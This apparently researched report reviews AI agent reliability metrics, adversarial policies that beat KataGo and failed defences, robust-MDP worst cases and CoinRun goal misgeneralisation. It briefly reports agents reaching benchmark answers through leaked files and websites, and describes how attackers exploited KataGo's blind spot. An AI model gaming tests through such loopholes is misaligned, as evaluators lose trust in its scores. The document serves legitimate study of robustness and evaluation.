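The measures of action types and order compare successful runs. If an agent looks up a booking, verifies the customer and issues a refund in one run, but verifies the customer first in another, the action types match perfectly. The order scores 0.33, because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits. All 15 agents were more consistent in the types of action than in their order. This may matter to an auditor, because looking up a stranger's booking before verifying the caller is a breach of privacy.

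Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that always follows one route may get stuck when something blocks it. Rabanser and colleagues let users drop any measure that conflicts with their goals. An agent with inconsistent outcomes can still be useful if its work is easy to check. A programmer with good automatic tests could run the random agent five times and have a 97% chance of getting working code at least once. The airline has no such test for refunds, and two customers with the same claim should get the same answer.

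The team set the models' sampling randomness to zero where the provider allowed it. Agents in ordinary use often run with more randomness, so they may be less consistent than the agents tested.

### Ratios that ignore ability

All three robustness measures divide accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1:

R = min(Acc_changed / Acc_normal, 1).

An agent with 20% accuracy in both conditions gets a perfect ratio of 1, while one that falls from 80% to 72% gets 0.9, although it still completes more than three times as many tasks. In practice, one agent with 34.4% accuracy on GAIA scores 1.00 on all three ratios. The ratio also compares only totals, so an agent would appear unaffected if a change made it fail ten tasks it had solved before and solve ten it had failed.

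Most agents score close to 1 on faults and data formats, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully. But the fault test exposes agents to few errors. The software selects 20% of tool calls for a fault. According to the paper's pseudocode, it then retries each selected call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before the agent sees an error. About 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore end in failure, so an agent that makes ten calls has about an 81% chance of never seeing one. The team acknowledges that its tests cover only some of the changes an agent will meet in use.

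Agents handled paraphrased instructions less well. The team had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. On GAIA, the agent with the best overall reliability scored 0.77, meaning its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves less room for misunderstanding because only a few actions are valid. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the instruction can lead an agent to run a different web search.

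Some of the paraphrases change more than the wording. In one of the paper's examples, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names Paris directly, which saves the agent two steps. Other rewrites may lose information, so a ratio below 1 is not always the agent's fault. People should check that the paraphrases are equivalent before using this score to choose between agents.

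The team left out deliberate attacks, such as the ones that beat the superhuman Go program. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, lists adversarial robustness next to the three Princeton measures.

### Whether an agent knows when it has failed

After each task, the team asks the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, and converts the answer to a number between 0 and 1. To measure calibration, they sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence c̄_b with its success rate ȳ_b:

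P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. Princeton University's *Methodology* page specifies ten bins. The Brier score uses each answer separately, with yᵢ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

P_brier = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, so an agent whose confidence carries no information gets 0.5. Three agents that each succeed half the time could score very differently:

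| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Always 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% on successes, 10% on failures | 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 |

The agent that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are much better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

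Only the Brier score counts towards the overall reliability score, and it depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. On GAIA, the agent with 79.2% accuracy has a Brier score of 0.80, but it would have scored 0.79 by always claiming certainty and 0.84 by always reporting 79% confidence. Its discrimination is 0.57, barely better than chance. By contrast, the agent with 68.5% accuracy has a Brier score of 0.84 and a discrimination of 0.80, so its confidence helps users decide what to check.

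A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objects that self-reported confidence can change with the phrasing of the question. Rabanser and colleagues respond that the alternatives are impractical for most users because companies do not give them access to a model's internal probabilities. That is a good reason to measure self-reports, but each score applies only to the phrasing used in the test.

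Benchmark errors also lower measured calibration. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. Suppose an agent solves all 50 tasks with complete confidence, but the answer key wrongly marks 24 of them as failures. Its measured accuracy and calibration both drop to 52%, while its outcome consistency stays at 1 because the same tasks are marked as failures every time.

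The Princeton team therefore used only the 26 tasks that Cuadron and colleagues had verified. Compared with the full set, accuracy rose, and predictability and safety improved for almost all agents, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. Results from the smaller set are more trustworthy but less precise, since each task counts for almost four percentage points.

### Safety and the average

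Safety here means keeping to the rules of the task and limiting the damage when a rule is broken. Compliance, S_comp, is the share of tasks with no violation. For each task that has one, the team takes the worst violation and gives it a weight of 0.25 (low severity), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). S_harm is 1 minus the average weight. The two combine as

R_safety = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm),

or 1 minus the probability of a violation times its expected severity.

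Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of the overall average because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that scored 0.80 on each of the other dimensions but caused a catastrophe on one task in a hundred would have a safety score of 0.99, and including that score would raise its average from 0.80 to 0.85. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

But the safety score is also an average, so it has a milder version of the same problem. An agent that makes a trivial mistake on 10% of tasks scores 0.975, which is worse than the 0.99 of the agent with the catastrophes, because the weights make a deleted database only four times as bad as a misnamed folder. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that agents' failures are often heavy-tailed, with many harmless ones and a few catastrophic ones. Such failures would be better measured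 by a conditional value at risk for harm or by a plain count of severe violations, which the Princeton paper also reports.

GPT-4o reads a record of the agent's actions to judge what counts as a violation and how severe it is. The PREreview reviewer points out that this requires a reliable judge of harm, which is itself an unsolved problem. GPT-4o's instructions also define a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula counts everything up to 8 as medium at most, so a data leak rated 7 gets half the full weight.

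Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a limitation and plan to check safety scores against human judgments. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting, where possible, how well such judges agree with people. Detecting some violations may not require a language model. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench, and ordinary software could compare many of those amounts with the booking records.

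The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. On the dashboard, compliance ranges from 0.67 for the least accurate agent to 0.99 for the most accurate.

### Small gains over 24 months

The overall score gives equal weight to three dimensions:

R = (R_consistency + P_brier + R_robustness) / 3.

R_robustness is the average of its three ratios. R_consistency averages outcomes, actions and resources, with action types and order sharing one third.

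Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models in the final version of the paper follow the same pattern. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Two GAIA agents have the same reliability, 0.82, although one is 25.7% accurate and the other 76.2%.

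The comparison with accuracy is weaker than it looks because reliability and accuracy scores use different scales. Suppose the random refund agent always takes the same steps at the same cost before its coin toss, ignores changes in wording and always reports 50% confidence. It gets 0.2 for outcomes and 1 each for actions and resources, so its consistency is 0.73. With a Brier score of 0.75 and a robustness of 1, its overall reliability is about 0.83, which would rank it seventh on the dashboard, ahead of nine real agents.

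Accuracy rises from 16.7% for the last agent on the dashboard to 74.6% for the first, while reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. The contrast is smaller when both are measured by their distance from a perfect score, with the share of failed tasks falling by 70% and the shortfall in reliability by 58%. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable.

The individual measures are stronger evidence. Discrimination has stagnated on GAIA, and no agent exceeds 0.87 on outcome consistency, even though estimating it from five runs biases the score upward. Rabanser and colleagues chose their measures before running the experiments, so they did not select them to produce this result. They advise users to look at individual measures. The PREreview reviewer criticises the lack of guidance on how to weight them.

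*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends similar measures but does not combine them. It requires minimum scores to be set before testing begins, so that a company cannot lower them after a bad result. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Princeton team also proposed to NIST that companies set reliability thresholds before an agent leaves testing, with higher thresholds for agents that handle money. The team does not say what the threshold for each measure should be.

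### Whether better models make the measures unnecessary

Some people expect agents to become reliable automatically as models improve, because an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree about such an agent but think it is far off. In their essay, they estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of failures stops mattering. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, since reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising linearly, but they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the last.

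Princeton's own experiment is too small to test whether an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and five runs of each of 26 tasks give only 130.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from Google DeepMind, includes newer models than those Princeton tested. It gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%.

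Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions right 89% of the time. The result still matters to someone who needs all four answers, though it does not reveal any special weakness. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, presents a stricter test from Microsoft that checks the records an agent leaves behind and requires twenty successes in a row. An agent with a 95% success rate would pass only 36% of the time, and it would need a 99.5% success rate to pass nine times in ten.

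Everyday office work is still much harder for agents than simple questions. ShellBench, a November 2026 benchmark from the OpenClaw Foundation, tests them on short requests set in realistically messy collections of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. Rubio-Licht's *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (2026) reports that agents using the leading models fail to fully complete four in ten tasks on average. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* article reports safety failures in 15.7% of attempts, across 53,100 runs with 12 models. At these failure rates, the argument from perfect accuracy doesn't yet matter much in practice.

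### The model, its software and rival definitions

Each Princeton score describes a trained model in one scaffold. During an audit, the team found that a missing software component had made agents fail every GAIA task that involved an Excel file. They also found that agents could reach the correct answers in a file on the test machine and on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They fixed these problems for the final version, but the errors show that a score can change greatly without any change to the model. Researchers use a separate measure, the cheating rate, to study how often agents exploit such loopholes.

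The scores are even weaker evidence about the algorithm that trained the model. Unlike Chan and colleagues, the Princeton team tested only finished models, and a company could retrain a model with the same method and get a different reliability profile.

In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the whole deployed system, including its instructions, tools, safeguards and human oversight. They define trustworthiness by five properties: reliability, robustness, safety, social-ethical alignment and operational integrity. They give some familiar terms new meanings, so reliability includes not refusing legitimate requests, and robustness includes resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents. Operational integrity covers staying within budget, recovering from tool failures and leaving a record that an auditor can follow.

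Formally, the trustworthiness of an agent a is

T(a) = E[m(a, s)], with s drawn from P_deploy,

where s is a situation, m(a, s) is a list of five scores, and P_deploy describes how often each situation occurs in real use. Rabanser and colleagues avoided the classical definition of reliability partly because nobody knows this distribution for agents. Qi and colleagues instead make estimating it the main task. An airline could start with its records of past requests, but these would contain few examples of rare disasters or new kinds of attack. The proposal allows evaluators to give dangerous situations extra weight, so someone still has to decide how much.

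In a trial with one agent, Qi and colleagues diagnosed its failures and changed the system to prevent them. Violations fell from four to one in a test of 24 situations (16.7% to 4.2%). They then applied the same changes to 13 systems and tested them on 100 situations. All 13 improved, and two got perfect scores. Even if those 100 situations were a random sample of real use, a system with a perfect score could still fail nearly 3% of the time.

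Other 2026 definitions add different properties. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* covers privacy and system security as well as safety and robustness. Qi and colleagues come closest to the European guidelines' concern for society because their category of social-ethical alignment covers discrimination, manipulation and the privacy of third parties. But this category mainly concerns how an agent treats people in a given situation. For example, an airline agent could treat every customer politely and equally while enforcing a refund policy that harms them all.

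## Adversarial attacks on a superhuman Go program

The Princeton team did not test its agents against opponents trying to make them fail. One of the clearest studies of such opponents is about Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best Go programs have been stronger than any human for years, so general weakness can't explain their failures.

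KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, was the strongest available when researchers attacked it. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches several moves ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

### An attacker that loses to beginners

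Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could make only legal moves. It had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position.

The attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. In self-play a program learns from both sides of the board, but the attacker learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker starting from random play would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, so the team began with early, weak versions and switched to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

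The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule stopped this attack completely. A new attacker, trained the same way against the patched program, found a different weakness. KataGo misevaluated the safety of a rare formation of its own stones and lost large groups that a beginner could have saved.

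At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this attacker. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72%. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be between about 58% and 84%.

The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on a public server it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Beginners can therefore beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat beginners. A single-scale rating can't represent this circle. KataGo's own estimates also gave little warning of a loss, putting its chance of winning above 99% for most of a typical lost game, often until one move before the capture.

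People can exploit the weakness too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, then won 14 out of 15 against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two extra stones when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. He won the deciding game with cautious, territorial play. The two opponents faced different versions of KataGo, but the contrast shows that a program's strength in normal games is a poor measure of its worst-case performance.

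### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of self-play games, 0.08% at first, started from positions like those the attacker creates. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. After further training against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo with this defence and tried two others. They trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds, and they separately trained a Go program based on a transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which KataGo's developer had suggested might explain the errors about large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers then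 trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker | Attacker's training cost, relative to the defended program's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (June 2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
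| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Each defence failed against an attacker trained to beat it. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers and amounts of search differ. Most of the attackers exploited variants of the weakness that Wang and colleagues had found, but the one that won 91% of games exploited an unrelated weakness.

The nine rounds made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the hardened program also became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the version of KataGo its training had started from, although Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go partly because playing well and resisting attack should not fundamentally conflict in it.

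The last row is less favourable to the transformer than it seems, because most of the computation used to train its attacker went into the original attacker, which others can reuse. The total was more than four times the computation used to train the transformer program, but adapting the original attacker took about 409 GPU-days (one graphics processor working for 409 days), compared with 563 for training the transformer. Even without adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

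Newer networks may resist the attack better. *ResTNet* (2024) introduced a partly transformer network that significantly reduced the attack's average success rate from 70.44%, though Tseng and colleagues describe it as still vulnerable. KataGo now has a transformer version too. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that this version plays better and misreads complicated fights less often. This is evidence of better ordinary play, but testing whether the weakness remains would require training an attacker against the new network.

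Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. Training against a varied population of opponents might help. So might finding attacks with less computing, since attacking took 18 times as much computing as defending in their nine rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one such method, MADRID, which searches, without training an opponent, for situations in which a policy fails.

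### Defining the worst case

For KataGo, the opponent is part of the environment because its replies help determine the next position. Each possible opponent therefore gives a different set of transition probabilities, and self-play tests the program under only one or, at most, a few of these sets.

A robust MDP extends the standard model to cover many possibilities at once. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey, give the objective as

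max over π of the min over (P, r) in F of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where P stands for the transition probabilities, r for the rewards, and F for the uncertainty set, which contains every combination the designers want to prepare for. The agent picks a policy π, and the formula scores it under the combination in F that is worst for it.

A successful attack puts an upper limit on this score. If F includes the attacker that won 97.3% of games, the 2022 version of KataGo wins at most 2.7% of games in the worst case. Failed attacks cannot establish a lower limit, because the next attacker might succeed. In the nine-round experiment, for example, three of the intermediate programs seemed to resist their attackers fairly well until the final attacker beat them too.

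Tseng and colleagues also propose measuring robustness by the cost of an attack. For a program π, they define

C_p(π) = the least computing needed to train an opponent that beats π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games,

where the opponent may use no more computing per move than π does. For the 2022 KataGo at 4,096 visits, C₀.₀₃ is at most about 10% of the cost of training KataGo. This is again only an upper limit, since a cheaper attack may exist. A related measure is how quickly a program's results improve when it has more time to search. By that standard, the undefended KataGo was not very robust, because ten million visits, over 2,000 times as many as 4,096, only reduced its losses from 97% to 72%.

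Under their third definition, a system is human-robust in a given environment if there are no moments at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently, deliberately get a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses the moments, so the person doesn't have to guess when the system is about to fail. A Go program can lose to a stronger player and still meet this standard. None of the programs Tseng and colleagues tested met it, because amateurs can defend against the attacks virtually every time.

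### Two routes and several worst cases

The hospital cart shows how much the choice of route depends on the uncertainty set. If the chance of tipping over is p, the ramp has an expected return of 8 − 20p, while the corridor returns 5. At the usual p of 0.1, the ramp is better, by 6 to 5. But suppose the hospital knows only that p is between 0.05 and 0.3, because cleaners sometimes mop the ramp. Someone then points out that a bed may block the corridor on up to one trip in five, leaving the cart stuck until the episode ends with a return of −20.

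| Route | Expected return at p = 0.1, corridor clear | Worst case, wet ramp | Worst case, wet ramp or blocked corridor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Corridor | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the set includes a wet ramp, the corridor is the robust choice, but adding a blocked corridor to the set makes the ramp the robust choice again. Even if the corridor is clear, the choice depends on whether the set includes any p above 0.15. All these sets are plausible, and we can't choose between them by mathematics alone.

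The distributionally robust MDP also uses information about how likely each model is. If the hospital knows that the ramp is wet on at most one day in five, the worst distribution gives the ramp an expected return of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, so the ramp is better than a clear corridor. Xu and colleagues report that this approach tends to produce less conservative policies.

Some of the conservatism comes from making the calculation feasible. Finding the best policy for an arbitrary uncertainty set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Researchers therefore often assume that the worst can happen independently in every state and for every action. Suppose a route has two ramps, the chance of getting past each is 0.9 when it is dry and 0.7 when it is wet, and the cleaners never mop both on the same day. The true worst chance of completing the route is 0.7 × 0.9 =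 63%, but the independence assumption allows both ramps to be wet at once and gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Some newer uncertainty sets can represent such connections between states. According to Xu and colleagues, how best to structure the set is still an open problem.

### Attacks on what the agent observes

A different formula covers agents that receive wrong information about an unchanged world. If s is the true state and s̃ is what the agent observes, the objective is

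max over π of the min over s̃ of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where the agent chooses its action from s̃ but the environment responds according to s. The difference between the two may come from a faulty sensor or from an attacker.

Suppose the cart has a moisture sensor and takes the ramp only when the sensor reads "dry". With correct readings, the expected return is 6 on dry days and 5 on wet ones. A false "dry" reading sends the cart up a wet ramp, where the expected return is 2. If the readings could be wrong on any day, the robust policy is to ignore the sensor and always take the corridor, which lowers the expected return by 1 on dry days. Researchers usually limit how far the observed state s̃ can be from the true state s. A tight limit lets the agent keep using the sensor, but without a limit, an agent that plans for the worst case gains nothing from even a good sensor.

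### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that a policy's return, or its chance of success, cannot fall below a stated level for any disturbance in a specified set, a guarantee that attacks cannot provide.

For small problems, engineers can calculate the limit directly. If p is at most 0.3, a cart that always takes the ramp has an expected return of at least 2. For a neural network, they can try to prove that its action stays the same for every observation within a distance ε of the true state. If they can prove this for every state the cart might reach, observation errors of up to ε can't affect the cart's return. This extends the local tests in the Spanish guide to whole episodes, but the number of states makes the proof difficult.

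Randomised smoothing avoids checking every state. The engineers deliberately add random noise to each observation and measure how often the agent succeeds. Because the noise already blurs the observations, a small additional shift can change the results only slightly. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, a success rate of q without an attack guarantees a rate under attack of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − δ/σ),

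where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and δ is the combined size of all the shifts in an episode (the square root of the sum of their squares). Suppose the noise in the cart's position readings has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the cart still reaches the ward on 90% of trips. An attacker with a total budget of 5 cm, or about 2.2 cm on each of five readings, cannot reduce that rate below 78%. The 90% has to come from test trips, so the certificate also carries the statistical uncertainty of the tests. It applies only to the cart with the noise switched on, which may perform worse than the original.

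The cart's certificate would cover small errors in position, whether caused by dirt on the sensor or a saboteur. It would not cover a wet ramp, a person who steps in front of the cart, or a policy the provider has since retrained. Like a consistency score, it also means little if the guaranteed performance is poor.

KataGo's failures show how important the choice of disturbance is. The program always saw the board correctly, so a certificate against observation errors could have been valid without preventing any of its losses. A proof that covered those losses would have to hold for every opponent KataGo might meet, and nobody has such a proof for a network of this size playing full games of Go.

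### How much to prepare for the worst

Supporters of worst-case robustness argue that nothing else can support a guarantee, because a good average describes only the tested conditions and an opponent can choose others. KataGo is a strong example for them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Those years of ordinary use tested KataGo far more than most products are tested, but they didn't reveal a failure that a beginner could have avoided.

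The argument overstates what is special about the worst case. Statistical tests support guarantees too, since a long enough series of trips without a spill puts a limit on the likely spill rate. That guarantee may not hold if future trips are different, just as a certificate may not hold if future disturbances fall outside the chosen set.

Critics reply that worst-case methods are too conservative, that the set of disturbances is arbitrary, and that most users encounter only natural variation. Examples of such variation include the paraphrased requests and failing tools in the Princeton tests and the unfamiliar game levels that other researchers use. The cart example supports the first two objections, since the cart's robust route changed twice as the set grew. Even the strictest supporters of worst-case methods have to exclude some disturbances. Tseng and colleagues imagine an all-powerful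 opponent that rigs the game against a machine but resigns as soon as a human intervenes. No feasible machine could be human-robust against such an opponent, so they define human robustness only for a specified environment.

The argument about natural variation is much weaker for a system that someone has a reason to defeat, because a failure that was rare in ordinary use can become common once somebody discovers it. After Wang and colleagues published their attack, other players used the same weakness to beat several of the leading Go programs. The argument is convincing when nobody benefits from the failure. A hospital, for example, can reasonably plan for the weather it usually gets. The AI Act makes a similar distinction by placing attacks under cybersecurity and other disturbances under robustness.

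A company could choose the set of opponents less arbitrarily by considering what an attack costs. It could require its system to withstand any opponent that can be trained for less than an attacker would gain by winning. Unlike a distance ε, that limit is based on something the company can estimate. The limit would have to be high, because computing gets cheaper and an attack can be reused once someone discovers it. The expert who gave KataGo a nine-stone handicap learned the attack by studying the attacker's games, without training anything.

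## CoinRun and performance in unfamiliar conditions

KataGo lost to opponents who were looking for a weakness. More often, a trained agent fails because its surroundings differ slightly from those it learned in, with nobody trying to defeat it. The usual test is to train an agent on one set of situations and score it on another. In video games the situations are levels, and the *generalisation gap* of a policy π is

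gap = J_train(π) − J_test(π),

the average return on the training levels minus the average return on unseen levels from the same generator. A large gap usually indicates overfitting, which means that the agent has learned the details of particular levels instead of a general skill.

### Closing the gap

At the time, RL researchers usually tested agents on the same levels used for training, which hid any gap between performance on those levels and on new ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple game called CoinRun to measure this gap. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates each level from a random seed, so researchers can make as many levels as they like and know which ones an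 agent has seen.

The team trained each agent for 256 million steps, on either a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or an unlimited supply. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents completed, averaged over five training runs, for a small network and for a deeper one called IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
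| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The deeper network's gap between training and test scores fell from 33 points to less than 2 when agents trained on 4,000 levels, and practically disappeared with 16,000. The small network's gap also eventually fell below 2 points, but about a third of that reduction came from agents scoring lower on their training levels. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without both scores.

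CoinRun later became one of the games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 training levels. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both training and test levels, so a small gap alone does not show that an agent generalizes well.

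Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends reporting the score of random play next to every generalization gap. In Heist, a Procgen maze game, his agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels, while random play scored 3.15. The result also depends on how the tester chooses moves from a policy, which gives each possible move a probability. The tester can draw a move according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In CoinRun, the same agents scored 5.72 under the first rule and 3.57 under the second, while random play scored 3.28. Of the 11 earlier codebases that tested agents on unseen levels, nine did not set the rule explicitly in the test. Keshari's main agents trained for about a third of the steps that Cobbe and colleagues recommend. The choice of rule would probably matter less for agents with more training, because their policies tend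 to favour one move strongly.

### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, far more than it takes to close the gap between training and test performance. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, as in the original game, but the team then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the experiment to explain the term.

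Two imaginary policies illustrate why ordinary test levels could not have revealed the problem. One looks for the coin and the other runs to the right. Both get past the obstacles on 98% of levels, and collecting the coin earns a reward of 10. When the coin is somewhere else, the policy that runs right touches it by accident on 30% of levels.

| | Coin seeker | Right runner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return on training levels | 9.8 | 9.8 |
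| Return on unseen levels, coin at the end | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Generalisation gap | 0 | 0 |
| Return on unseen levels, coin moved | 9.8 | 3.0 |

The coin is always at the right-hand end of a training level, so a policy that goes to the coin and one that goes to the end earn the same reward. Their test scores are also equal, because the unseen levels come from the same generator. Testing on a million more of these levels would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two policies. Training on more levels makes an agent better at avoiding obstacles, which shrinks the gap between training and test scores, but the reward still doesn't favor going to the coin over going to the end.

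Moving the coin separates the two goals and lets testers distinguish two kinds of failure that both produce a low return. Langosco and colleagues counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and one that reached the end without the coin as a goal failure. They also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The real agents missed the coin somewhat less often, so it may have influenced them slightly.

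Moving the coin showed that the agents weren't heading for it, but they could have been trying either to move right or to reach the wall at the end. The team therefore made the wall passable. Agents that reached it kept going in all 114 cases, which suggests that they had learned to move right. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, so someone who inspected only the critic would have misidentified the agents' goal.

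Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

where τ is the path the agent takes, p_agt is the probability of that path for something steering towards a goal, and p_dev is its probability for something that merely reacts to what is in front of it. The formula correctly classified four kinds of path in a small grid, but the researchers had constructed those paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible for larger problems. In practice, testers have to guess what the agent's goal might be and devise a situation that separates it from the intended one.

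The reward in these experiments was correct throughout, and the agents scored badly on it once the coin's position changed. This differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward.

### Robust to which changes?

The CoinRun agents were robust to new arrangements of platforms and obstacles but not to a new position for the coin. A robustness score therefore applies only to the kinds of changes tested, and NIST's definition of robustness does not specify which kinds to test.

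If engineers trained the medicine cart in a thousand simulated hospitals that all had the ward at the end of the main corridor, it might work perfectly in another thousand hospitals of the same kind. But in a hospital with the ward halfway along the corridor, it would carry the medicines past the ward without spilling any and leave them in a storeroom at the end. Staff would notice if the cart stopped, but they might not notice this mistake until a patient missed a dose.

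Improving the cart's skills could make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings and a separate estimate of reward. With a better model, the agent makes fewer incompetent mistakes, but if the reward estimate is biased, it also becomes better at reaching the wrong goal.

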